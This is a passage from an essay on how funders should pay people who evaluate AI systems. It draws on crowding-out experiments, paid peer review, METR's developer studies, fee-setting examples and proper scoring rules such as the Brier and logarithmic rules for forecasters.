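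In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped in week 17. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as something they could buy. The study did not test pay for work, so it is only indirect evidence on wages, but it is closely relevant to penalty clauses in contracts.

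### Larger tests find less of it

DellaVigna and Pope (2017) ran a far larger experiment in *What Motivates Effort?*. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each of them $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each person scored a point per pair of presses. They randomly assigned people to 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in one paragraph. These are the results for nine of the versions.

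| Offer, on top of the $1 | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| A gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| A 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 |
| 10 cents to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,918 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

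DellaVigna and Pope tested for crowding out by offering some people 1 cent per 1,000 points. Someone with an average score earned one extra cent for ten minutes of key-pressing, which they might well have found insulting, yet people given this offer scored 24% higher than those offered nothing. DellaVigna and Pope had used the other piece rates to predict the score if the tiny payment did not reduce motivation. They predicted 1,893 points, ten more than the actual result.

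Before anyone had seen these results, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, to forecast them. They told the experts the scores for no piece rate, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. The experts did well overall, but their largest error was on the tiny payment, where on average they expected crowding out to lower the score by about 12%. About 35% of them expected people to score lower with it than with no piece rate.

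The experts may have been relying on famous studies. DellaVigna and Pope found six earlier papers that compared very low pay with no pay, with results in both directions. The average effect was close to zero, at −0.06 standard deviations, but it became −0.44 when they weighted each paper by its citations. People who know this literature mainly through its best-known papers will therefore tend to expect more crowding out than the six papers found on average.

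Funders who want to know whether a payment will offend people should ask several experts. In DellaVigna and Pope's companion paper, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), the average of the 208 forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Full professors and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than their colleagues.

One weakness of the key-pressing experiment as a guide to AI-safety work is that hardly anyone enjoys pressing keys. DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that theories of crowding out may not predict any harm for such a task, and they estimate that the workers' own motivation, the s in the formula, was very small. The workers had also come to the website to earn money. So the experiment is good evidence that a tiny payment doesn't offend people who are already working for pay, but much weaker evidence about volunteers.

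In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce chose a task that people do enjoy, tasting and rating cookies. Volunteers did this in two sessions, in return for more cookies at the end, and thought it was market research. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents per cookie, and at the start of the second that the payments had ended. Others were never paid.

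Paid volunteers rated 62% more cookies than unpaid ones in the first session and worked 29% faster, according to Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, an interview with Esteves-Sorenson. In the second session, those who had lost their pay still rated slightly more cookies than those who were never paid, although the theory that payment weakens existing motives predicts a slump. Their ratings seemed sloppier, but the evidence is only suggestive. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also found no harm to performance in a group that knew in advance it would be paid for only the first session. The sloppiness looks more like annoyance at losing pay unexpectedly than a loss of interest in the task.

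Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found none that reported time spent, output, and output per hour. Someone who works faster may spend less time on a task and finish just as much, and a researcher who records only the time will conclude that pay did harm. Many of the experiments in Deci, Koestner and Ryan's meta-analysis relied on time. The tests that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed were also small, typically with 15 participants. Even if that means 15 people in each group, a difference must reach about three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, which is about twice the average effect in that meta-analysis. Small experiments that found significant harm therefore tended to exaggerate it.

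### Paid peer review

Assessing an AI company's safety case is much more like peer review, in which researchers evaluate a manuscript for a journal, than like cookies or key-pressing. The reviewer is a specialist who writes a judgement that is hard to check, usually unpaid and out of duty or interest. If payment weakens such motives, reviewers should become less willing, slower or more careless when a journal starts paying them.

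Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran the first large experiment, with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned referees to a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, or a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it. A fourth group knew that the journal would publish their review times. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues alternated two-week blocks with and without an offer of $250 per review at *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024. They sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer.

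*Biology Open*, a journal run by the Company of Biologists, changed much more at once. It recruits a pool of reviewers in advance, who agree to a strict timetable. It pays £220 per manuscript and nothing for a late or poor review, according to *Biology Open 2025*, an editorial by the journal's editor-in-chief (Gorelick, 2026). The journal ran a small pilot in 2024 and made the system the default for new submissions in spring 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for 2025.

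| | *Journal of Public Economics* | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | $250 per review | £220 per review, if good and on time |
| Compared with | The same deadline, unpaid | Unpaid invitations | The journal's conventional review |
| Agreed to review | Little or no change | 53%, against 48% unpaid | 67%, against 23% |
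| Speed | Median 8 days shorter | Median 11 days, against 12 | Average 5.5 working days to a decision, against 37.7 |
| Quality | Little or no change | Median score 75 out of 100 in both groups | Fewer low-scoring reviews |

Payment did not make experts less willing to help in any of these trials. At *Critical Care Medicine*, the difference in acceptance was small enough to be chance, but 95% of the paid reviewers who accepted finished their reviews, compared with 88% of the unpaid ones. Overall, 50% of paid invitations produced a review, compared with 42% of unpaid ones, and the confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. Most of that would go to people who would have reviewed for free. The 206 paid reviews cost about $51,500, and at the unpaid rate the same invitations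 would have produced about 175, so each extra review cost roughly $1,650.

Acceptance rose by 44 percentage points at *Biology Open*, but most of that rise probably isn't due to the money alone. Its paid reviewers had already joined a pool and agreed to the terms, whereas reviewers under the conventional system received unsolicited invitations. At *Critical Care Medicine*, where the offer of money was the only planned difference between the two groups, acceptance rose by five points. Some people presumably joined the *Biology Open* pool for the £220, so payment may have helped in a way that comparing responses to invitations can't isolate.

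Chetty, Saez and Sándor found that shortening the deadline from six weeks to four made referees substantially faster without any payment, and that adding the $100 payment took off a further eight days. Publishing review times also helped, especially with tenured professors, who responded less to money and deadlines. *Biology Open* introduced its deadline, contract and payment together, so the effect of payment alone can't be isolated there. Funders who want evaluations sooner should set a shorter deadline before they offer a bonus for speed.

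Funders of evaluations will care most about quality, but the evidence on it is thinner. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) reports that editors at *Critical Care Medicine* rated only 205 of the 333 reviews. The typical score was the same for paid and unpaid reviews, but a quarter of the paid reviews scored 66 or lower, compared with 70 or lower for the unpaid ones. With so few ratings, payment could have lowered the average score by four or five points without the study detecting it. In the *Biology Open* pilot, the editors who judged the reviews apparently knew which reviewers were being paid, as a reader noted on PREreview, a website for comments on unpublished papers. The editor-in-chief also helped write the evaluation of his own scheme. *Biology Open* accepted nearly the same share of manuscripts under both systems (59% and 61%), which makes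 a large fall in standards unlikely.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor also came close to repeating the psychologists' test on real experts, because their payments ended while the referees kept reviewing. After the payments ended, referees who had earned $100 were no slower than those who had always had the four-week deadline without pay. None of the schemes had much effect on how quickly people reviewed for other journals, where they might have begun to resent working for nothing.

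The *Biology Open* pilot also tried a fixed fee. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes two contracts, one paying £220 per manuscript and the other £600 a quarter, for which the reviewer had to handle every request up to three manuscripts. The retainer costs £200 per review if the journal sends three manuscripts and £300 if it sends two, so it is cheaper only if the journal sends all three. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that all the pilot manuscripts met the seven-working-day limit, whichever contract the reviewer had. There were only 20 manuscripts, and two of the journal's ten editors handled them all, so the pilot can't show which contract works better.

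### Paying people who would do the work anyway

The danger of crowding out looks greatest when a previously unpaid worker gets a token sum, or when the work benefits others, as with the pupils collecting donations. Even then it isn't certain. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, in *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, studied hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, whom a public-health organisation had recruited to sell condoms. They randomly gave some a small commission, some a large one, some a public display that marked each sale with a star, and the rest a volunteer contract. Neither commission crowded out the volunteers' motivation, but neither raised sales much, and the star display worked best.

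Crowding out is a minor worry for people who already have a salary or a contract, such as METR's staff or freelance red-teamers. They know the job and have agreed to be paid for it, so a bonus changes little about what the work means to them. A much better reason to avoid a large bonus for evaluators is that paying for outcomes distorts the work, as it did when the quality of the factory workers' output fell.

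Paying volunteers takes more care. A foundation that asks thirty specialists to comment on an evaluation plan should either ask them to do it as a favour or pay them what their time is worth, because a $10 voucher could make them see the favour as a badly paid job. If the budget covers only $10 each, a letter telling each contributor which of their comments changed the plan would be better. It would cost almost nothing, and in Deci, Koestner and Ryan's meta-analysis, praise raised people's interest in a task.

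Some of OpenAI's outside assessors already decline payment. A funder can make declining easy by asking about it privately on the payment form, and can offer to send the fee to a charity of the expert's choice. People in the key-pressing experiment worked harder when their effort earned money for the Red Cross than when it earned nothing, though less hard than when they earned money for themselves. They worked about equally hard whether the Red Cross got 1 cent or 10 cents. A small donation can therefore motivate people almost as well as a larger one, at least on a dull task.

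Strict terms don't seem to deter experts who see them before signing. *Biology Open*'s reviewers accepted a short deadline and the risk of earning nothing, and 98% of those who took on a review finished it. Imposing the same terms on people who had reviewed on trust for years would be riskier, because the change might suggest that the funder no longer trusted them. Funders would probably do best to introduce new conditions with new contracts and explain the reason for them.

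Small fines for lateness are risky with committed people. Suppose an evaluator owes a report before an AI company releases a model, and the contract deducts $100 for each day of delay. An evaluator who would have worked through the weekend to avoid letting anyone down may decide that two more days are worth $200. If the deadline matters, the contract should pay nothing for a late report, as at *Biology Open*, or the funder should attach no money to the deadline and explain what depends on it.

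Funders should be clear about when temporary funding will end. The cookie tasters who lost their pay without warning became careless, while those who knew the schedule from the start showed no drop in performance. A funder with money for one year should say so in the first email, and shouldn't expect people to continue unpaid in the second year merely because they believe in the work.

Payment could also crowd out work that no contract mentions. Unpaid forecasters might correct each other's mistakes or warn the organisers about a badly worded question, then stop once they are paid only for their own forecasts. The funder can count these contributions for a couple of months before the first payment and keep counting afterwards. If a panel of twenty goes from thirty corrections a month to ten, the funder should ask a few of the forecasters why before changing the fee.

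## Setting the fixed fee

A fixed fee only has to be large enough for the worker to accept, but experts differ in the minimum they will accept, so the fee determines which experts a funder gets. If those who decline would have given different answers from those who accept, a low fee makes the results misleading. The closest evidence from AI evaluation comes from METR, which ran much the same study twice, paying $150 an hour the first time and $50 the second.

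### METR's two rates

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first study of how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers on open-source projects. Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster.

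METR asked each developer for at least 20 hours and funded about 40, so a developer could earn roughly $3,000 to $6,000, mostly for work they would have done anyway. In return, developers recorded their screens, logged their time and worked without AI on about half of their tasks. Only 51 people filled in the interest form. METR chose about 20 who had a long record on their project and were available, and several of those left early for reasons unrelated to the study. The 246 tasks took about 490 hours, so the developers' pay came to about $74,000.

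Developers failed to finish 13 of the tasks they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard. The missing tasks probably didn't distort the result much, because developers who finished everything they had committed to were also slower with AI, by 21%. But one developer later said they probably wouldn't take part again because they didn't want to lose AI on half of their work.

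The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. If those tasks also took about two hours each, the study cost around $80,000, nearly the same as the first, for more than three times as many tasks. But Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. More developers were refusing to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

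A study can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the study will find 5%. METR's second study estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

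METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for these refusals, and that the lower pay probably contributed. This ranking is plausible but hard to confirm, because both the pay and the AI tools changed between the studies and METR didn't offer anyone $150 in the second one. Developers may also find it easier to tell a researcher that they like using AI than that the fee is too low.

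The two causes are also hard to separate because the fee compensates people for working without AI. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer's time is worth $100 an hour. If the coin toss rules out AI, they work 18 extra hours, worth $1,800. METR would pay them $900 for those hours at $50 an hour, a loss of $900, or $2,700 at $150 an hour, a gain of $900. They would therefore submit the task at the first study's rate of $150 and withhold it at the second study's rate of $50. As AI improves, the extra hours increase, and so does the loss for anyone paid less than their time is worth. Some developers also dislike working by hand, so even $150 an hour might not be enough for them.

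METR has considered paying more in future, in shorter and more intensive experiments. It can also change what it asks people to do. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to work on the same task with one of two AI models. People with the stronger model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This design removes the two main causes of the selection problem, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody can hold back a task. But it only compares the two models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

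### Paying by the hour

METR paid by the hour in both studies. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished task, to encourage developers to work fast, but worried that they would split tasks into smaller ones or lower their standards. It would have been hard to tell when developers were splitting tasks for the money, because METR had asked them to break up long tasks, ideally into pieces of two hours or less.

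Hourly pay could reward slowness, but METR expected the hourly rate to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part. This is believable because the developers were working on their own projects and METR funded a limited number of hours, so anyone who dragged out one task had less paid time for the next. Dragging out tasks would bias the comparison only if people did it more in one half of the tasks than in the other. METR also checked the reported hours against the screen recordings, and the two gave almost the same result (24% and 25% slower with AI on the same set of tasks).

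Evaluators paid by the hour don't usually get to work on their own projects, so a funder has less protection against slow work. A cap on hours and a short log of how each hour was spent would help. The log is also useful for setting the next fee, since experts who regularly spend 15 hours on a job advertised as 10 earn a third less per hour than the funder thinks.

### Bonuses for people who take part in AI tests

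Some AI evaluations need ordinary users rather than experts, and researchers often add a small bonus to the fee. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied how well people answer exam questions with help from a chatbot. The researchers recruited people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid $5 for a task that took about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour. They first ran a pilot with 100 people and no bonus, then one with 60 people who earned another 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $1.30.

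On the mathematics questions, which both pilots covered, accuracy was about three percentage points higher with the bonus, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer. Chang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two pilots, so chance or differences between the groups may explain some of this small gap. The payment showed no sign of backfiring, as very small payments sometimes do, but these people had come to the website to earn money.

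The bonus was too small to pay for much extra effort. At $12 an hour, a minute is worth 20 cents, but someone who spends another minute on a question and raises their chance of getting it right from 60% to 70% gains only one cent on average. If the bonus did make people try harder, it may have done so by showing them that correct answers mattered, which could also have been stated in the instructions.

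Chang and colleagues also worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, but they found no evidence that it did. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone corrected their own wrong answer after talking to the chatbot, the new answer was the one the chatbot had given. They kept the bonus for the full study of 650 people, where base pay totaled $3,250 and the bonus could add at most $845.

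Other researchers' bonuses are a poor guide to the right amount. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described their pay, 47 combined a base fee with a bonus. Most researchers set the amounts by rule of thumb and didn't explain them, though a few cited the minimum wage or the hiring website's recommendations. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and the few that deliberately varied pay reached different conclusions about whether it mattered.

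One team in the review told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus for thorough work, then paid it to everyone. This may be harmless with strangers on a website, but a funder who tried it on a panel of AI evaluators would probably lose their trust, since many of them know each other and would tell each other what they were paid.

Larger bonuses can cause a different problem in an uplift study, which measures how much AI helps people do a task by comparing people who have access to it with a control group who don't. The comparison fails if the control group secretly uses AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Paskov and colleagues point out that strong performance rewards make the task feel more like real life but may also push the control group to cheat. If a correct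 answer is worth $100, for example, the control group has the most to gain from using a chatbot on their phones.

Several interviewees wanted to give participants incentives to follow the rules instead of relying only on monitoring. Others suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could leave out their data. The fee can serve both purposes if it depends on taking part and answering honestly about rule-breaking, and not on the score. Someone who admits to using a chatbot should get the full fee, because withholding it would give later participants a reason to lie.

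### Who a budget can reach

One of the researchers interviewed, who was studying AI in legal work, recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. A study with $60,000 that needs eight hours from each person could recruit 25 lawyers at $300 an hour or 187 students at $40 an hour. With participants split into two equal groups, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations if it used students, but only a very large effect of about 1.1 if it used lawyers.

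The students are the better buy if AI helps them about as much as it helps lawyers. But a chatbot that knows basic contract law may help a student a lot and a law firm partner not at all, and testing more students wouldn't reveal the difference. A funder with $60,000 could spend $36,000 on 15 lawyers and the rest on 75 students. This wouldn't measure the effect on lawyers precisely, but it might show whether their results were very different from the students'.

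Published rates give a rough idea of what people have accepted for different kinds of work.

| Work | Date | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants answering questions with a chatbot, Chang and colleagues | 2025 | About $12 |
| Professional forecasters, RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2025 season | $20 to $25 |
| Freelance red-teamers, OpenTrain AI's advert | 2026 | $40 to $65 |
| Experienced developers, METR's second study | From August 2025 | $50 |
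| Experienced developers, Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | $150 |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, so its rate for forecasters is no longer available. It offered the same $200 a month to professionals and professors in subjects it covered, even if they had never made a forecast. It also offered training, a credential for their CV, contact with other good forecasters and a chance to inform US policy. A graduate student might value these more than the money. A senior specialist probably already has the credential and the contacts, so the $20 to $25 an hour would have been most of the offer's value to them.

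A funder can see from a published rate that somebody accepted it, but not who turned it down. METR's rate of $50 an hour left out some programmers and some tasks, so it may not be workable for skilled programmers in general.

### Working out a fee

A busy expert will usually accept if the fee, plus whatever else they get from the work, is worth at least as much as what they would otherwise do with the time. The lowest fee they will take is therefore

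lowest fee = hours × value of an hour elsewhere − value of taking part

Suppose a foundation wants specialists to review a plan for testing whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. The review takes 12 hours, including two hours of calls and paperwork. Forty people, in four groups of ten, could do it well. Each would value the interest of the work and the chance to be useful at $600.

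| Group | Value of an hour elsewhere | Lowest fee for 12 hours | Lowest fee for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | $40 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff at nonprofits | $80 | $360 | $40 |
| Independent consultants | $150 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Engineers at AI companies | $250 | $2,400 | $1,400 |

At $50 an hour, the fee is $600. The students and the nonprofit staff accept, and the other 20 people decline. The foundation may not notice a problem, because it has 20 willing reviewers for $12,000. But if only the engineers have run such tests inside a company, the panel may miss a flaw that any of the engineers would have spotted in an hour.

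Doubling the fee to $1,200 brings in the consultants, but the foundation then has to pay everyone $1,200. Thirty reviewers cost $36,000, which is $24,000 more than before, or $2,400 for each of the ten consultants added. Half of the increase goes to reviewers who would have accepted $600. Bringing in the engineers too would require a fee of $2,400 per reviewer, for a total of $96,000.

Cutting the work is cheaper. If the foundation fills in the paperwork itself and shortens the plan so the review takes eight hours, the consultants will accept $600, and thirty reviewers will cost $18,000. The engineers will still decline, but the foundation could ask each of them for a two-hour call about the riskiest part of the plan. Two hours of their time is worth $500, so they should accept that fee even if they get nothing else out of the call.

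The hardest number to estimate is what an hour of an expert's time is worth elsewhere. Experts who consult have a usual rate and will often share it. Salaried experts may be giving up an evening with their children, and some will need their employer's permission to take outside money, in which case a higher fee won't help. The foundation can learn more by asking everyone who declines whether the problem was the money, the hours or something else. If most say the hours, the foundation should shorten the job before raising the fee.

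## Paying forecasters for accuracy

A funder can pay forecasters for accuracy on top of a fixed fee. This is easiest when the question resolves before the contract ends. For example, if a contract runs until the end of January, the funder can pay in full for the accuracy of a forecast about whether an AI company will release a certain model by Christmas. Funders need other methods to reward accuracy in forecasts about 2040.

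### Formulas that make honesty pay

Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave the correct outcome rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a website that awards points for accurate forecasts, describes a naive scoring rule of this kind, in which the score equals that probability. Suppose a funder pays $1,000 times the score, and a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely. Reporting 80% earns $800 if the event happens and $200 if it doesn't, or $680 on average. Reporting 100% earns $1,000 or nothing, or $800 on average. Anyone who understands the formula will report 0% or 100% on every question, so the funder can't tell how confident each forecaster actually was.

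A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. The quadratic rule, one of the two best known, uses the Brier score. If q is the reported probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then on a $1,000 scale

pay = $1,000 × (1 − (x − q)²)

A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a Brier score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero if they report p and positive if they report anything else, so they earn the most on average by reporting p. Misreporting by ten percentage points costs them $10 on average, and misreporting by one point costs them 10 cents.

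The other common choice is the logarithmic rule:

pay = a + $1,000 × ln(probability given to what happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a is a fixed sum that the funder has to add because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Ignoring constants, the forecaster's expected payment is p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). Raising q increases the first term at a rate of p/q and reduces the second at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). These rates are equal only when q = p, so the forecaster again expects to earn the most by reporting honestly.

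The rules differ most for very unlikely events. For example, a forecaster might believe there is a 1% chance of an AI-caused disaster this year but report 0.1%, perhaps to avoid looking alarmist.

| Loss on a $1,000 scale | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens, forecaster said 1% | $980.10 | $4,605 |
| Disaster happens, forecaster said 0.1% | $998.00 | $6,908 |
| No disaster, forecaster said 1% | $0.10 | $10.05 |
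| No disaster, forecaster said 0.1% | Less than a cent | $1.00 |
| Average cost of saying 0.1% while believing 1% | 8 cents | $14.07 |

Most people would pay 8 cents to avoid looking alarmist. But a 1% risk is ten times a 0.1% risk, and a funder worried about catastrophes may want to know which it is. The logarithmic rule is better for questions about such small probabilities.

Neither rule gives forecasters much reason to research rare events, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and an afternoon's reading would show which. The reading would raise their expected pay by 8 cents under the quadratic rule and by about $5 under the logarithmic one. Research that turned a 50% guess into either 30% or 70% would raise it by $40 under the quadratic rule. A funder who wants serious work on a rare catastrophe should therefore pay a fixed fee for the research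 time. The funder can also ask about more likely events that would have to happen first, since accuracy pay gives forecasters more reason to research those.

Losses under the logarithmic rule have no limit. Someone who reports one in a million loses $13,816 if the event happens, and someone who reports zero loses an infinite amount. No funder could collect such a debt, but forgiving it would give some forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose the fixed sum is $5,000 and the funder promises that forecasters will never owe anything. Someone who believes the probability is 1% expects to keep $4,944 by reporting 1% and $4,950 by reporting 0%, because the promise caps their loss at $5,000 if the event happens.

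Limiting the reports themselves, for instance to between 0.1% and 99.9%, is safer. For questions whose answer is a quantity, such as a date, Metaculus does something similar by adding a small constant to every forecast, which prevents extreme scores. With a 0.1% limit, the most a forecaster can lose on the $1,000 scale is $6,908, so the funder has to set aside that much per forecaster for each question. If the funder can set aside only $1,000, it has to shrink the scale to about $145. The dishonest report in the table then costs $2.04, which is still 25 times its cost under the quadratic rule.

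The quadratic rule is probably good enough when most of the probabilities lie between 5% and 95%. It is also easier to explain, and the most anyone can lose is known in advance. The funder should check how much of the money rewards accuracy. Suppose a panel answers 40 questions at $100 each. Someone who says 50% every time earns $3,000 of the possible $4,000, while someone with an average Brier score of 0.15 earns $3,400. The funder would do better to pay the $3,000 openly as a fixed fee, plus $4,000 × (0.25 − average Brier score).

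Whatever the scale, payment should rise linearly with the score. Murphy and colleagues point out that a proper scoring rule may otherwise stop encouraging honesty.

### Does accuracy pay improve forecasts?

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest evidence. It randomly assigned forecasters to groups. One group was scored with a proper scoring rule, another had an incentive to predict other forecasters' forecasts, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. This is good evidence that incentives make forecasters more accurate, but it doesn't show how much money is needed.

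*Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy pay with a flat fee while keeping expected earnings equal. Ordinary survey participants forecast inflation a year ahead. The flat-fee group received $2 at once and $4 a year later. Others could earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast, and the amount halved for each percentage point of error. The average forecast was 6.1% with the flat fee and 2.7% with accuracy pay, which was much closer to what professional forecasters expected. Accuracy pay also reduced the spread of answers by about a third, and participants spent longer on the questions and rounded their answers less.

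They searched for information only slightly more, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from answering more carefully. Drobot and colleagues also paid some people by the naive rule, giving them $10 times the probability they had assigned to the range that turned out to contain the inflation figure. This rule rewards people for putting all their probability on one range, which may explain why these people gave narrower distributions. The single-number forecasts are therefore better evidence of extra care.

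Paying for accuracy would probably improve experts' forecasts less, because experts already give sensible answers to questions in their field and have reputations to protect. Drobot and colleagues cite an older study in which incentives made no difference to professional forecasts. In other studies they review, paying households for accuracy had no apparent effect on their beliefs about recessions and unemployment.

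Asking people to look up an answer can work about as well as paying them for accuracy. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, paying for accuracy improved people's estimates of public school spending but not their estimates of average earnings in different professions. The improvement probably came from looking up the answer online, because simply encouraging people to use a search engine had almost the same effect. Survey researchers may consider this cheating, but funders usually want forecasters to look things up and can ask them to.

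In the best-known experiment on whether pay makes people more honest, explaining the pay in detail made them less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, showed students on screen the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. Their pay followed a version of the quadratic rule in which a better score brings a better chance of winning $8. In theory, people paid this way do best by reporting honestly, even if they dislike risk.

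Danz and colleagues ran the experiment with about 60 students in each group. When they showed students exactly how each answer would change their chances of winning, 41.5% of the reports were false. When they said only that honest answers gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were false. The false reports in the group that saw the numbers leaned towards 50%. Among students who started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round, the share of false reports rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to about 34% in the last two.

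In the experiment, a dishonest report could look like cheap insurance against the less likely urn. A student who knew that the chance of red was 80% but reported 70% lowered their overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. Their chance of winning if the urn turned out to be blue rose from 36% to 51%. One student explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed that reports tended towards 50%.

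Professional forecasters answer many more questions for higher stakes than students in experiments, and they may be less tempted to misreport. Still, a funder loses little by truthfully telling forecasters that honest reports earn the most and putting the formula in an appendix. Danz and colleagues offered the exact payment rule on request to the 60 students who hadn't seen the numbers, and only one asked for it. Simplicity also saves effort. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* found that two payment methods designed to reward honesty took significantly more mental effort than simply asking people what they believed.

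### Mixed pay in practice

Forecasting panels that pay for accuracy usually pay a fixed fee as well. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey on AI, effort is only loosely related to the fee, judging by the time each group takes.

| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | About $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | About $56 |
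| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | About $17 |

The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the survey's timer stops when people leave the page to look something up. Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the money, and they were nearly twice as likely to write more than 100 words to explain a forecast. LEAP didn't assign people to these groups at random, so these differences don't show that lower pay makes people work harder. They do suggest that the fee mainly gets experts to take part, and that the time people spend depends more on their habits and pride in forecasting.

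LEAP (Murphy and colleagues) bases its accuracy prizes on proper scoring rules. It uses the Brier score for probabilities and, for low, middle and high estimates, a rule with separate penalties for estimates that are too high and too low. The low estimate should have a one in four chance of being too high, so the penalty for overshooting is three times the penalty for undershooting by the same amount. For example, if a panelist's low estimate of AI's share of US electricity is 5%, a true figure of 3% brings three times the penalty of a true figure of 7%.

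Murphy and colleagues also adjust scores for the difficulty of the question, and they design the prizes so that answering an extra question never reduces anyone's chance of winning. Panelists with inside information can skip a question, which matters when some of them work at AI companies and could win a prize by forecasting their own employer's plans. After three surveys, LEAP excluded people for careless work if they had averaged under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation. Only two experts and 35 members of the public met both conditions, which suggests that the fixed fee did not lead to much careless work.

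The Social Science Prediction Platform ties a larger share of its pay to accuracy, through the $300 bonus for the more accurate half of its panel. In a half-year with 20 surveys, a panelist has to complete 16 to earn the fixed $200, or $12.50 per survey. The weakness of the bonus is that a tiny difference in accuracy near the middle of the ranking can decide who gets the $300. Like the call-centre bonus, it does little to motivate people far from the cutoff, and it gives those just below it near the end of the year a reason to gamble.

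A sliding scale would cost about the same. Suppose the average Brier scores of a panel's members run from 0.15 (best) to 0.25 (worst), with the middle member at 0.20. The funder could pay each member $3,000 × (0.25 − average Brier score). The best member would get $300, the middle one $150 and the worst nothing, and even a small improvement in accuracy would raise any member's pay.

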